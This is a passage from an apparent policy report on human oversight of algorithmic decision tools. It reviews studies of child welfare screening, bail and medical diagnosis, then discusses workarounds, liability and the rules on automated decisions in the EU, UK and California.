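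Whether human corrections appear to improve decisions can depend on what researchers assume about missing outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges and tested two extreme assumptions, that all the defendants the judges detained would have behaved well if released, and that none would have. Depending on the assumption, from 0 to 98 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

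Studies also differ in what they compare. Some test whether people decide better with a system than without it, and others test whether people using the system decide better than it would alone. A hospital could find that its doctors make fewer mistakes with the software than without it, but more than the software would make alone.

### The AFST's faulty scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues used a software fault in Allegheny County to study how staff treated wrong scores. After the county introduced the AFST in August 2016, some of the tool's database queries returned zeros for families who did have records, so it calculated their scores from incomplete data. The researchers later recalculated each score and compared it with the one shown to the screener. They examined 11,802 reports from up to December 2017 in which the screener had a real choice. Most of the displayed scores were correct or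 nearly so, but some were wrong enough to add or remove a report's "mandatory" label.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of all reports that displayed the label, but only 57 per cent of those that displayed it by mistake. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. They investigated reports that should have carried the label about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

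The outcomes of the investigations support the staff's choices. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency went on to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

Staff treated reports with the same displayed score differently, which is evidence against strong automation bias. They also took the tool into account. After its introduction, the investigation rate for reports that belonged in the mandatory group rose from 58 to 71 per cent, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 per cent. But staff were less good at noticing when a score was too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. More than half of the wrongly labelled reports still led to an investigation, although something the caller said may have justified some of these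 investigations.

The study is retrospective, and nobody assigned the wrong scores at random, so the affected families may have differed from others in ways that influenced the staff. Its measure of a good decision is the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. If a worker and the corrected model both overrated the danger to a child because the family had a long file, the study would count the worker's decision as a success.

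The fault was also one that staff could detect, because the correct records were still in the county's data system and a screener who opened them could find the history that the score didn't reflect. But if the model itself gave too much weight to some part of that history, the file would look consistent with the score.

The staff had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) gives some reason to doubt that they would. In a study of child abuse hotline screening, less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. The newer workers' decisions were not necessarily worse, but if a fault returned, workers who follow the scores closely would be less likely to depart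 from wrong ones.

### Racial disparities in the same agency

A total error count does not show which groups the errors affect. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the AFST would have treated Black and white children more unequally if it had decided alone. It compares the staff's actual decisions between August 2016 and 2018 with a hypothetical rule that investigated every report with a score of 15 or more.

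The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and they repeated the analysis. According to Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, following the rule would have meant investigating 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points. The first version of the paper gave gaps of 20 and 9 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to staff who considered everything they knew about a report and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

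The size of the improvement depends on the rule used for comparison, which the county never used in practice. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 58 per cent of all children, many more than the staff did. Under a stricter rule that covered only reports with the mandatory label, it would have investigated 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children. That gap of 11.7 points is still wider than the staff's, but by much less than under the first rule.

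Before they had the tool, staff investigated 50.5 per cent of Black children and 42.7 per cent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. Staff kept most of the tool's disparity out of their decisions, but the earlier gap hardly changed. A gap in investigation rates is not always unfair, since one group of children may face more danger or need more help.

The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. At first, the tool alone appeared to be right for 51.0 per cent of children and the staff for 46.5 per cent. After the correction, the figures were 48.4 and 50.4 per cent, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either was more accurate. They had doubts about the measure anyway, because it tested how well staff predicted the outcomes that the tool was built to predict, and the staff had a different aim.

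Overrides can also widen racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely, which increased the racial gap across the state.

### Bail judges and hiring managers

Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using data on 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of arrest for a new crime, and recommended detention for those with the highest new-crime score. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

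A judge might override the algorithm because of a general preference for releasing more people or fewer, or because of a different view of who is risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 83 with the lowest risk scores. They then calculated

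Δ = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate,

where misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A positive Δ means that the judge chose less accurately than the algorithm would have.

The judge would have detained some of the 83 low-scoring defendants, so how those defendants would have behaved if released is unknown. The researchers estimated this from other judges' cases. Defendants came before whichever judge was on shift, so the judges saw similar groups. If one judge released nearly everyone below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those defendants shows roughly how the whole low-scoring group would behave. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers plotted misconduct rates against release rates across judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent.

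On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than chance. But the remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, so banning overrides would have prevented some good decisions.

The better judges had similar political affiliations and years of experience to the others, and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. But they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who belongs to the better group, so a court could not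 simply use them to decide whose overrides to allow.

These judges had little opportunity to learn anything beyond the information the algorithm used. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The report contained some facts that the algorithm left out, such as a description of the charges and signs of mental illness. The law gave the judges only one aim, to prevent misconduct while releasing most people. Having one aim makes their accuracy unusually easy to measure, but the result is harder to apply to a child welfare team with several aims.

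Angelova and colleagues cite similar evidence from hiring. Research by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li in 2018 found that managers with high override rates made worse hires overall. The study compared managers, so it does not show that every override was a mistake, but it suggests that the managers who relied most on their own judgement did not have especially good judgement.

Medical findings are less consistent. According to the same review, most departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by any measurable difference in how patients respond to treatment. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not suit them.

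### A randomised trial in child protection

*Better Together?* offers the strongest evidence that people can use a score well without obeying it. Its trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five workers decided which reports to investigate. A computer chose at random which households' scores the teams could see. The teams did not have to look at them, but their notes recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of cases where it was available.

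Grimon and Mills tracked 4,681 children through statewide hospital records. Hospitals record injuries whether or not the agency investigated, so the records also showed outcomes for many of the children whose reports the teams closed. The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit that doctors associate with maltreatment into an index of harm. Children whose teams had access to the score had less harm on this index, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

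Their hospital admissions for injury were 21 per cent lower, but the evidence for this is weaker. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 7 times in 100. An earlier version of the paper reported a 29 per cent reduction. The trial detected no effect on later reports to the agency or on removals from home, although it was too small to measure removals well.

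The teams achieved this by changing which reports they investigated, though not by targeting the children with the highest scores. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the score. When they had the score, children whose reports they closed went on to suffer somewhat less harm, and investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without it.

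The discussion notes give a clue to how this happened. The score covered only the family's past, not the new allegation. Teams that had the score mentioned siblings and custody slightly more often and used more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history and left more attention for what had changed. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The researchers could not rule out that any reminder to think about family history would have had the same effect.

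The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers estimated how well it might have done. They assumed that it would investigate the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores and, in its favour, that no child would be harmed by its closing reports the workers had chosen to investigate. Teams with the score did slightly better than this best case, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract says that people and algorithm together would outperform automation, but this comparison does not establish that. Still, matching such a generous estimate counts somewhat in the teams' favour.

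The researchers also asked whether making investigations compulsory for high scores would have helped. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score and about 0.1 above when they could. Teams that could see the score had already found many of the children a compulsory rule was meant to catch, so the rule would have added many investigations for a modest gain.

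### Experiments with failing systems

Field studies seldom show what people do when a good system suddenly breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated such a breakdown with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026). The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

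Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers told them it had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had scripted its recommendations so that 90 per cent were right for the first ten recordings, 60 per cent for the next ten, 50 per cent for the third ten and none for the last ten. In that final set, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before answering, and the other half had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing it.

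Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. At the start they did worse than the system, so their overrides must have introduced more errors than they corrected. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so every override was right, but participants still accepted about 42 per cent of the recommendations. Afterwards, only six people mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5 per cent said they had noticed.

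Answering before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, participants who did so got 52 per cent of their final answers right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. Their initial answers were no less accurate than before, but they lost confidence in them sooner than they lost trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves because they had heard that the system was so accurate. Teams in Douglas County also formed a view before they saw the score, but they almost never gave it up. A first answer therefore protects people from a bad recommendation only if they are confident enough to keep it.

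The participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information, and almost half had no professional experience. Real systems also rarely drop from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline would give doctors more time to notice, but the change would be harder to see in any one day's results.

Wrong advice had an even larger effect in research on mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Like the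 heart-sound study, this experiment measured how people react to supposed AI advice, and the researchers chose how often that advice was wrong.

Overseers can also miss errors that follow a pattern across many people. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair system or one that discriminated. They followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those who worked with the fair system made less gender-biased choices, but their own biases still affected the results. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may have seen no reason to intervene.

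What people hear about a system beforehand may change how they treat it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and warnings about its errors reduced the bias they picked up. The heart-sound participants had instead heard an impressive accuracy figure. But a warning that makes people more suspicious of every output could also lead them to reject more correct ones, which would increase errors if the system is accurate.

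### Why the findings differ

These studies disagree largely because only in some of them did people know something useful that the system did not. The AFST's screeners had spoken to callers and could open the records that the faulty software had missed. The Colorado teams had read the new allegation. The bail judges, however, relied mostly on the report that contained the algorithm's own data, and the heart-sound participants had only the recording and a picture. Angelova and colleagues cite a study that fits this pattern, in which AI predictions improved radiologists' decisions on average only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background.

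Extra information alone does not make decisions better, however. Most of the judges also had facts that the algorithm lacked, and these seem to have made their decisions less consistent. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. People need to know which facts matter, and that is hard to learn without finding out how their earlier decisions turned out.

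Feedback of this kind is often missing or one-sided. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime but never about a detained one who would have caused no trouble, which teaches caution more than accuracy. The seed sorters had a better way to learn because the company could plant the seeds, which let them compare image patterns with how the seeds later grew.

Public scrutiny does little to improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct rates changed little, and the judges soon returned to their usual habits.

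A recommendation can also change the consequences a decision has for the person who makes it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. One possible reason is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. People who override or follow a system to protect themselves are not really testing whether it is right, so there is little reason to expect their choices to correct its errors.

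Checking automated advice takes time and effort. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking time pressure and complex tasks to excessive reliance on such advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more when a result is harder to verify. The Colorado teams sometimes discussed a report for 15 minutes or more, while the bail judges had many cases to get through and little contact with defendants. But the heart-sound participants could replay each recording as often as they liked and still missed the breakdown, so time helps only if people have a reason to use it to check.

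The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice in the mammogram experiment but made no difference with heart sounds, and the better bail judges had served no longer than the others. Years in the job may matter less than practice at making the decision without the system. The AFST's first screeners had that practice, but an agency that hires new staff after introducing a tool will gradually lose it unless the new staff are trained on cases without a score.

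The system's accuracy affects all of these comparisons. The heart-sound participants made the results worse while the system was working well and better once it was failing, although their unaided skill had not changed. An agency therefore cannot rely on a single evaluation to tell whether human corrections help. It would have to check again after each major update, using a random sample of all decisions and not just the overrides. It would also need an outside source of outcomes for detained defendants and closed reports, like the hospital records in Colorado, and many agencies have none.

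## Whether a workaround counts as meaningful human oversight

A person can improve a decision without overseeing the system behind it. Suppose a caseworker secretly raises a foster child's score, and the extra money this brings keeps the child in a good home. The caseworker's manager still thinks the software worked, and nobody can check how the caseworker will score the next child. By contrast, a supervisor who reads a file, overrules the software and signs the reasons has exercised control, even if the decision later turns out to be wrong.

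### The practices compared

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, describes oversight as the work of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The table turns the conditions of control into four questions about each practice. It leaves out intentions, because people can use any of these practices for good or bad ends.

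| Practice | Can the person change the outcome? | Do they know enough? | Can others see the act? | Can someone answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Yes, if the decision is theirs | Sometimes | Rarely | For the decision, but not for the weight given to the output |
| Formal override | Yes, within the organisation's limits | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, the person who signs it |
| Input adjustment | Yes, if they control the data | Usually about the case, rarely about later effects | No | Seldom |
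| Shadow records | Only if someone acts on them | Often | Only close colleagues | Seldom |
| Tactics without authority | Sometimes, mostly in their own case | Rarely | Partly | The organisation, if somebody can force it to |

A formal override comes closest to meaningful oversight. It leaves a name, a date and usually a reason, so a reviewer can ask the person to defend it. But a signature doesn't prove that the person understood the case. Immigration supervisors' signed overrides were as visible as any others, yet their frequency followed the electoral cycle. Targets and informal pressure can also leave people with almost no power to override in practice.

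A hotline screener who discounts a score has the same power over an ordinary report. The screener who knew that a father was in jail also had the necessary knowledge, but one who dismissed a score as "just history" may not have. In both cases, a manager can ask why the screener closed the report, but the file does not show how the score affected the decision. Someone who never opens the scores makes an entirely human decision, which may be a good one, but they are not overseeing the system because they do not evaluate anything it produces.

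Adjusting the inputs can give a worker more power than an override does, since no supervisor has to approve it. The foster care staff who raised scores before a difficult holiday season knew the child well, but they knew less about what would happen to the data, which other people might later use to judge a therapy or train a model. Adjusting the inputs also undermines accountability. The caseworker's name is on the assessment, so the agency could punish them for a false entry, but nobody reading it would know that the caseworker had made a judgement that could be questioned.

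Notes and conversations are useful because they often contain information that the official record leaves out, but they don't change an outcome until someone acts on them. On a hospital ward, a colleague who reads out the chart at the door can see what the nurse does and object. A bed number written on a scrap of paper provides no such check, and the paper is thrown away after the shift.

Drivers who decline low fares and claimants who appeal against debts contest a system from outside. The company can see which trips drivers decline but not why, and an appeal usually changes only one case. The patients who built insulin software are an exception, since they met most of the conditions for meaningful oversight of their own treatment. None of these people could oversee decisions about anyone else.

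### What workarounds add and what they hide

Software applies a rule to everyone who fits it, including people who fit it for reasons nobody foresaw. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, gives everyday examples. An algorithm marks a warehouse worker as underperforming for clocking in late after a visit to the dentist. Another draws the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected.

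Staff could correct either mistake in a minute if the organisation allowed it. If it does not, a workaround may be the only way for the facts of the case to affect the result. The organisation could redesign the system, but that won't help the warehouse worker facing a warning this week. The best argument for workarounds is that they can improve tracking when nothing else will do so in time.

A workaround helps only when the person handling the case knows to use it, and the system's designers don't hear about the problem. Suppose ten screeners share a hotline and three of them can recognise repeated calls from feuding parents. A family in such a dispute then has a 30 per cent chance of reaching someone who will set the inflated score aside. Two families with identical records can get different treatment because their calls came in on different shifts.

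The work also takes time and causes worry, and no budget accounts for either. Nurses made unplanned efforts to get doctors to pay attention to a sepsis alert, and other nurses who followed every medication rule gave up their breaks. If these efforts stop because staff are tired or leave, the protection disappears even though the software hasn't changed.

An organisation can take credit for the protection its workers' discretion provides while making that discretion harder to exercise. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes Allegheny County's statement that its screening tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects", given workers' willingness to use their own discretion. Yet the county had told those workers little about the model, and some of them felt under pressure not to disagree with it.

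These objections are strongest against secret workarounds. A nurse who tells the ward manager about the colleague at the door gives the hospital a chance to make the practice official and staff it properly. But even a good workaround shows only that somebody had control on that occasion. An organisation would have to make the same control available to whoever is on duty before it could claim that the workaround provides oversight.

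### The person nearest the failure

When an automated system fails, the person using it may take the blame for faults that others built in. Madeleine Clare Elish, who co-wrote the study of the sepsis nurses, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in 2019 that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the moral and legal impact of a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

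One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its automated systems failed and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually. The EDPS says they were unable to respond partly because they relied on those systems and understood them poorly. It also quotes Elish's point that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute. An investigator who blames only pilot error overlooks the training and design that put the pilots in that position.

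The same thing can happen in public agencies. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The three companies that produced the system and the police chief all blamed the people who used it. The chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But police leaders had chosen the technology despite its known weakness with Black faces, and the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

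A workaround makes it easier to blame the worker after an accident. A nurse who scanned a label on a cart instead of the patient's wristband has broken a rule, even if the hospital knew that the wristbands did not scan, and cannot claim to have followed the official procedure.

Operators can still be at fault. Green accepts that the Detroit officers could have investigated more thoroughly. If nobody close to a decision had to answer for it, operators would have less reason to work carefully. But they should be held responsible in proportion to what they could have known and changed, and their managers should answer for the time, tools and training they provided.

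### Liable without control

In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a person does little more than approve what the software has decided. Having that person involved can exempt the organisation from rules that apply only to fully automated decisions, and it provides someone to hold liable.

Wagner considers the driver of a partly self-driving car. Research he cites found that drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control when the automation hands over, and 30 to 40 seconds to control the car adequately. A driver with five seconds before a collision is legally in charge but can do almost nothing. Wagner also considers a border officer who receives a tip from software that analyses passenger records. He thinks the officer is unlikely to skip the search, though in theory free to ignore the tip, because police also use the searches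 to test and calibrate the software. The officer is personally liable for a bad search, but Wagner found no framework for holding the developers liable.

Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. The person overseeing the system may have little time, few relevant qualifications, heavy liability or poor support. They may also have to adapt to the system, lack some of the relevant information, or either lack the authority to change the decision or not use it regularly. Polish job counsellors, short of time and wary of the ministry, show several of these signs, and the EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. The counsellors did have relevant knowledge of the claimants, however, so the list works better as a guide than as a score.

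The expectation of regular disagreement is the weakest item because, as with medication alerts, the frequency of disagreement means little unless the system's error rate is also known.

Wagner proposes that people's liability should match how much control they have, rather than falling entirely on either the human or the machine. He points to aviation, where European rules call for a "just culture". Frontline staff are not punished for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. This approach suits honest misjudgements, including a mistaken override, but it fits workarounds less well because they are deliberate departures from procedure. If a hospital treated every workaround as a wilful violation, staff would soon stop reporting them, so the hospital would have to ask whether the official route was usable at the time.

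### Oversight as cover for a flawed system

Green's objection is broader, because it applies even to oversight that an organisation sets up in good faith. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be meaningful. Those seven generally called for people who could overrule the algorithm, understood it and considered all the relevant information, but none precisely defined meaningful involvement.

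According to Green, most research shows that people cannot oversee algorithms in the way these policies require. They defer to bad advice, reject good advice and often add biases of their own. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more. If this is right, a policy of human oversight makes a flawed algorithm easier to defend without making it safe. An agency can promote the software as more objective than its staff and then, when critics find errors, reply that staff make the final decision. Green cites Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm's precision while describing it as only a "second opinion".

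In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that any score that does change sentences needs to be good enough for that purpose.

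The dilemma is a little oversimplified. A judge could reasonably let a score tip a borderline case and ignore it in others, which is what informing a decision normally means. But the court would then have needed some way to tell when a score had changed the outcome, and a judge's assurance is weak evidence. Researchers saw the score change decisions by some child welfare workers who had also said it never did.

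Evidence since 2022 makes Green's first step look too general. Colorado teams that could see a risk score did about as well as a generous estimate of what the algorithm would have achieved alone. Green himself notes that Allegheny's staff caught many wrong scores. People can oversee a system in some settings, especially when they have relevant information that the system lacks. An agency still has to show that its setting is one of them.

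This is close to what Green proposes. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If officials trusted the algorithm only with frequent overrides, they would have to improve or abandon it. The proposal deals with faults that show up before adoption, but Allegheny County could not have learned from any review which father would be in jail when a particular call came in, so somebody on duty would still need the power to act on that information.

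In a proposal summarised by the EDPS, Johann Laux keeps human overseers but assumes from the start that they will sometimes be careless, biased or self-interested, an approach he calls "institutionalised distrust". Organisations would justify their systems, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions, give each body a narrow mandate, and disclose how oversight works and how it performed in tests. People could challenge the results in court. This addresses Green's worry about false security better than asking each worker to try harder, but it costs more, and a small job centre may not have enough staff to rotate.

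Green's argument applies especially to workarounds. If staff secretly correct an algorithm's mistakes, its results improve, and the agency or vendor can present the improvement as proof that the algorithm works. The corrections unintentionally legitimise the system, and do so more effectively than an oversight policy because critics cannot see them.

### What people expect from a human decision

Oversight also matters to the people affected by the decisions, apart from its effect on accuracy. Research that Green cites found that people consider algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and find being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Many laws therefore let people ask for a human review. But this puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know about the right or have time to use it.

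The EDPS says that organisations should explain automated decisions well enough for people to understand and challenge them. A hidden workaround does little to help people do this. A foster child's family never learns that a caseworker manipulated the score on their behalf, and bank customers who were given an invented reason for a refusal were disputing the wrong explanation. An accurate explanation of a decision based on altered data would have to mention the alteration, which the worker wants to keep hidden.

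### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European law focuses on the decision rather than the worker. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

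Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, organizations may be tempted to add a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in joint guidelines, which require human involvement to be more than "a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

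SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and passed it to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it, even though a person at the lender made the final decision.

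In consumer lending, this means that oversight is judged by how much the result depends on the score, even when a bank employee signs the decision. A loan officer who regularly weighs the score against an applicant's actual finances may take the decision outside Article 22, while one who refuses everyone below a threshold probably does not. The judgment does not set a precise measure of how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the article to apply, so a court has to look at what the lender does in practice.

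The ruling also covers systems that select people for closer attention. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) advised the Dutch government on tools that select tax returns and benefit applications. In August 2025, the authority's *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) urgently asked for a plan to test the tax administration's selection tools against Article 22.

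### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for companies that build high-risk AI systems and organisations that use them. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to stop the system, decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Disregarding is the Act's equivalent of discounting, so overseers who disagree with an output do not always have to override it.

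Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. A hospital or job centre could not meet these duties just because an employee had found a way round the software.

These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

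### The British test

UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording appears in Article 22A of the UK GDPR and, for law enforcement, in section 50A of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. Anyone applying section 50A must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular cases.

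The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, says they replace a general ban with narrow exceptions with a more permissive system that has safeguards. A British employer can now more easily let software make decisions, but must tell people about each decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention.

In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, sets out requirements for human oversight to be meaningful. The reviewer should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, consider the relevant data, and have both influence over the result and the authority to change it. They also need enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. They have to do this for every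 decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

The ICO treats a decision as automated if a person only enters the data and the system then decides. A foster caseworker who adjusts a score may in fact determine the result, but on this reading the official process contains no human decision. Human involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person affected, so a successful appeal against a debt remedies an automated decision but does not turn it into a human one.

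When the ICO examined automated recruitment, it found a large gap between employers' claims and their practice. Most employers said they used the tools for decision support, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicks the button.

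The manager may have considered the green candidates carefully, but that did not help the red ones, who had the most to lose from a wrong score. An employer who relies on workarounds has the same problem. If a manager sometimes phones a promising red candidate, that candidate gets a human decision, but the other rejections remain automated.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which adds rules on automated decisions to California's Labor Code, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

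That information can include managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). The employer must tell the worker in writing that it primarily used AI, describe the data and name a person who can explain the decision. Workers can also ask to see the data, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026).

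Requiring other evidence is better than asking someone to look at the output again. Bail judges who worked mainly from the algorithm's data had little basis for correcting it, whereas a personnel file may at least contain the dentist's appointment. But "corroborate" could encourage reviewers to look for evidence that supports the dismissal. A long personnel file will often contain something critical, so a reviewer should have to consider evidence in the worker's favour as well. An employer can also try to avoid the duty by saying it did not rely "primarily" on the software, which a dismissed worker will find hard to disprove.

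### Testing whether people catch mistakes

Tests of meaningful human oversight usually start with the share of outputs that people reject. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends this figure only as a basis for further investigation, and its final guidance of July 2025 includes override rates among the measures to monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). An audit cited by the EDPS found that police in Spain followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. That rate alone cannot establish whether the police deferred too readily or the system was right about 95 per cent of the time.

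In a more direct method, the organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether staff object. The Dutch authority compares this to mystery shopping. Airport security already uses a similar method, with software called Threat Image Projection that inserts pictures of fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images of luggage, then immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. This keeps screeners alert and gives them feedback they rarely get from real luggage.

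Suppose a job centre plants 20 wrong profiles and its counsellors reject 12 of them. The estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, with an approximate 95 per cent margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.21,

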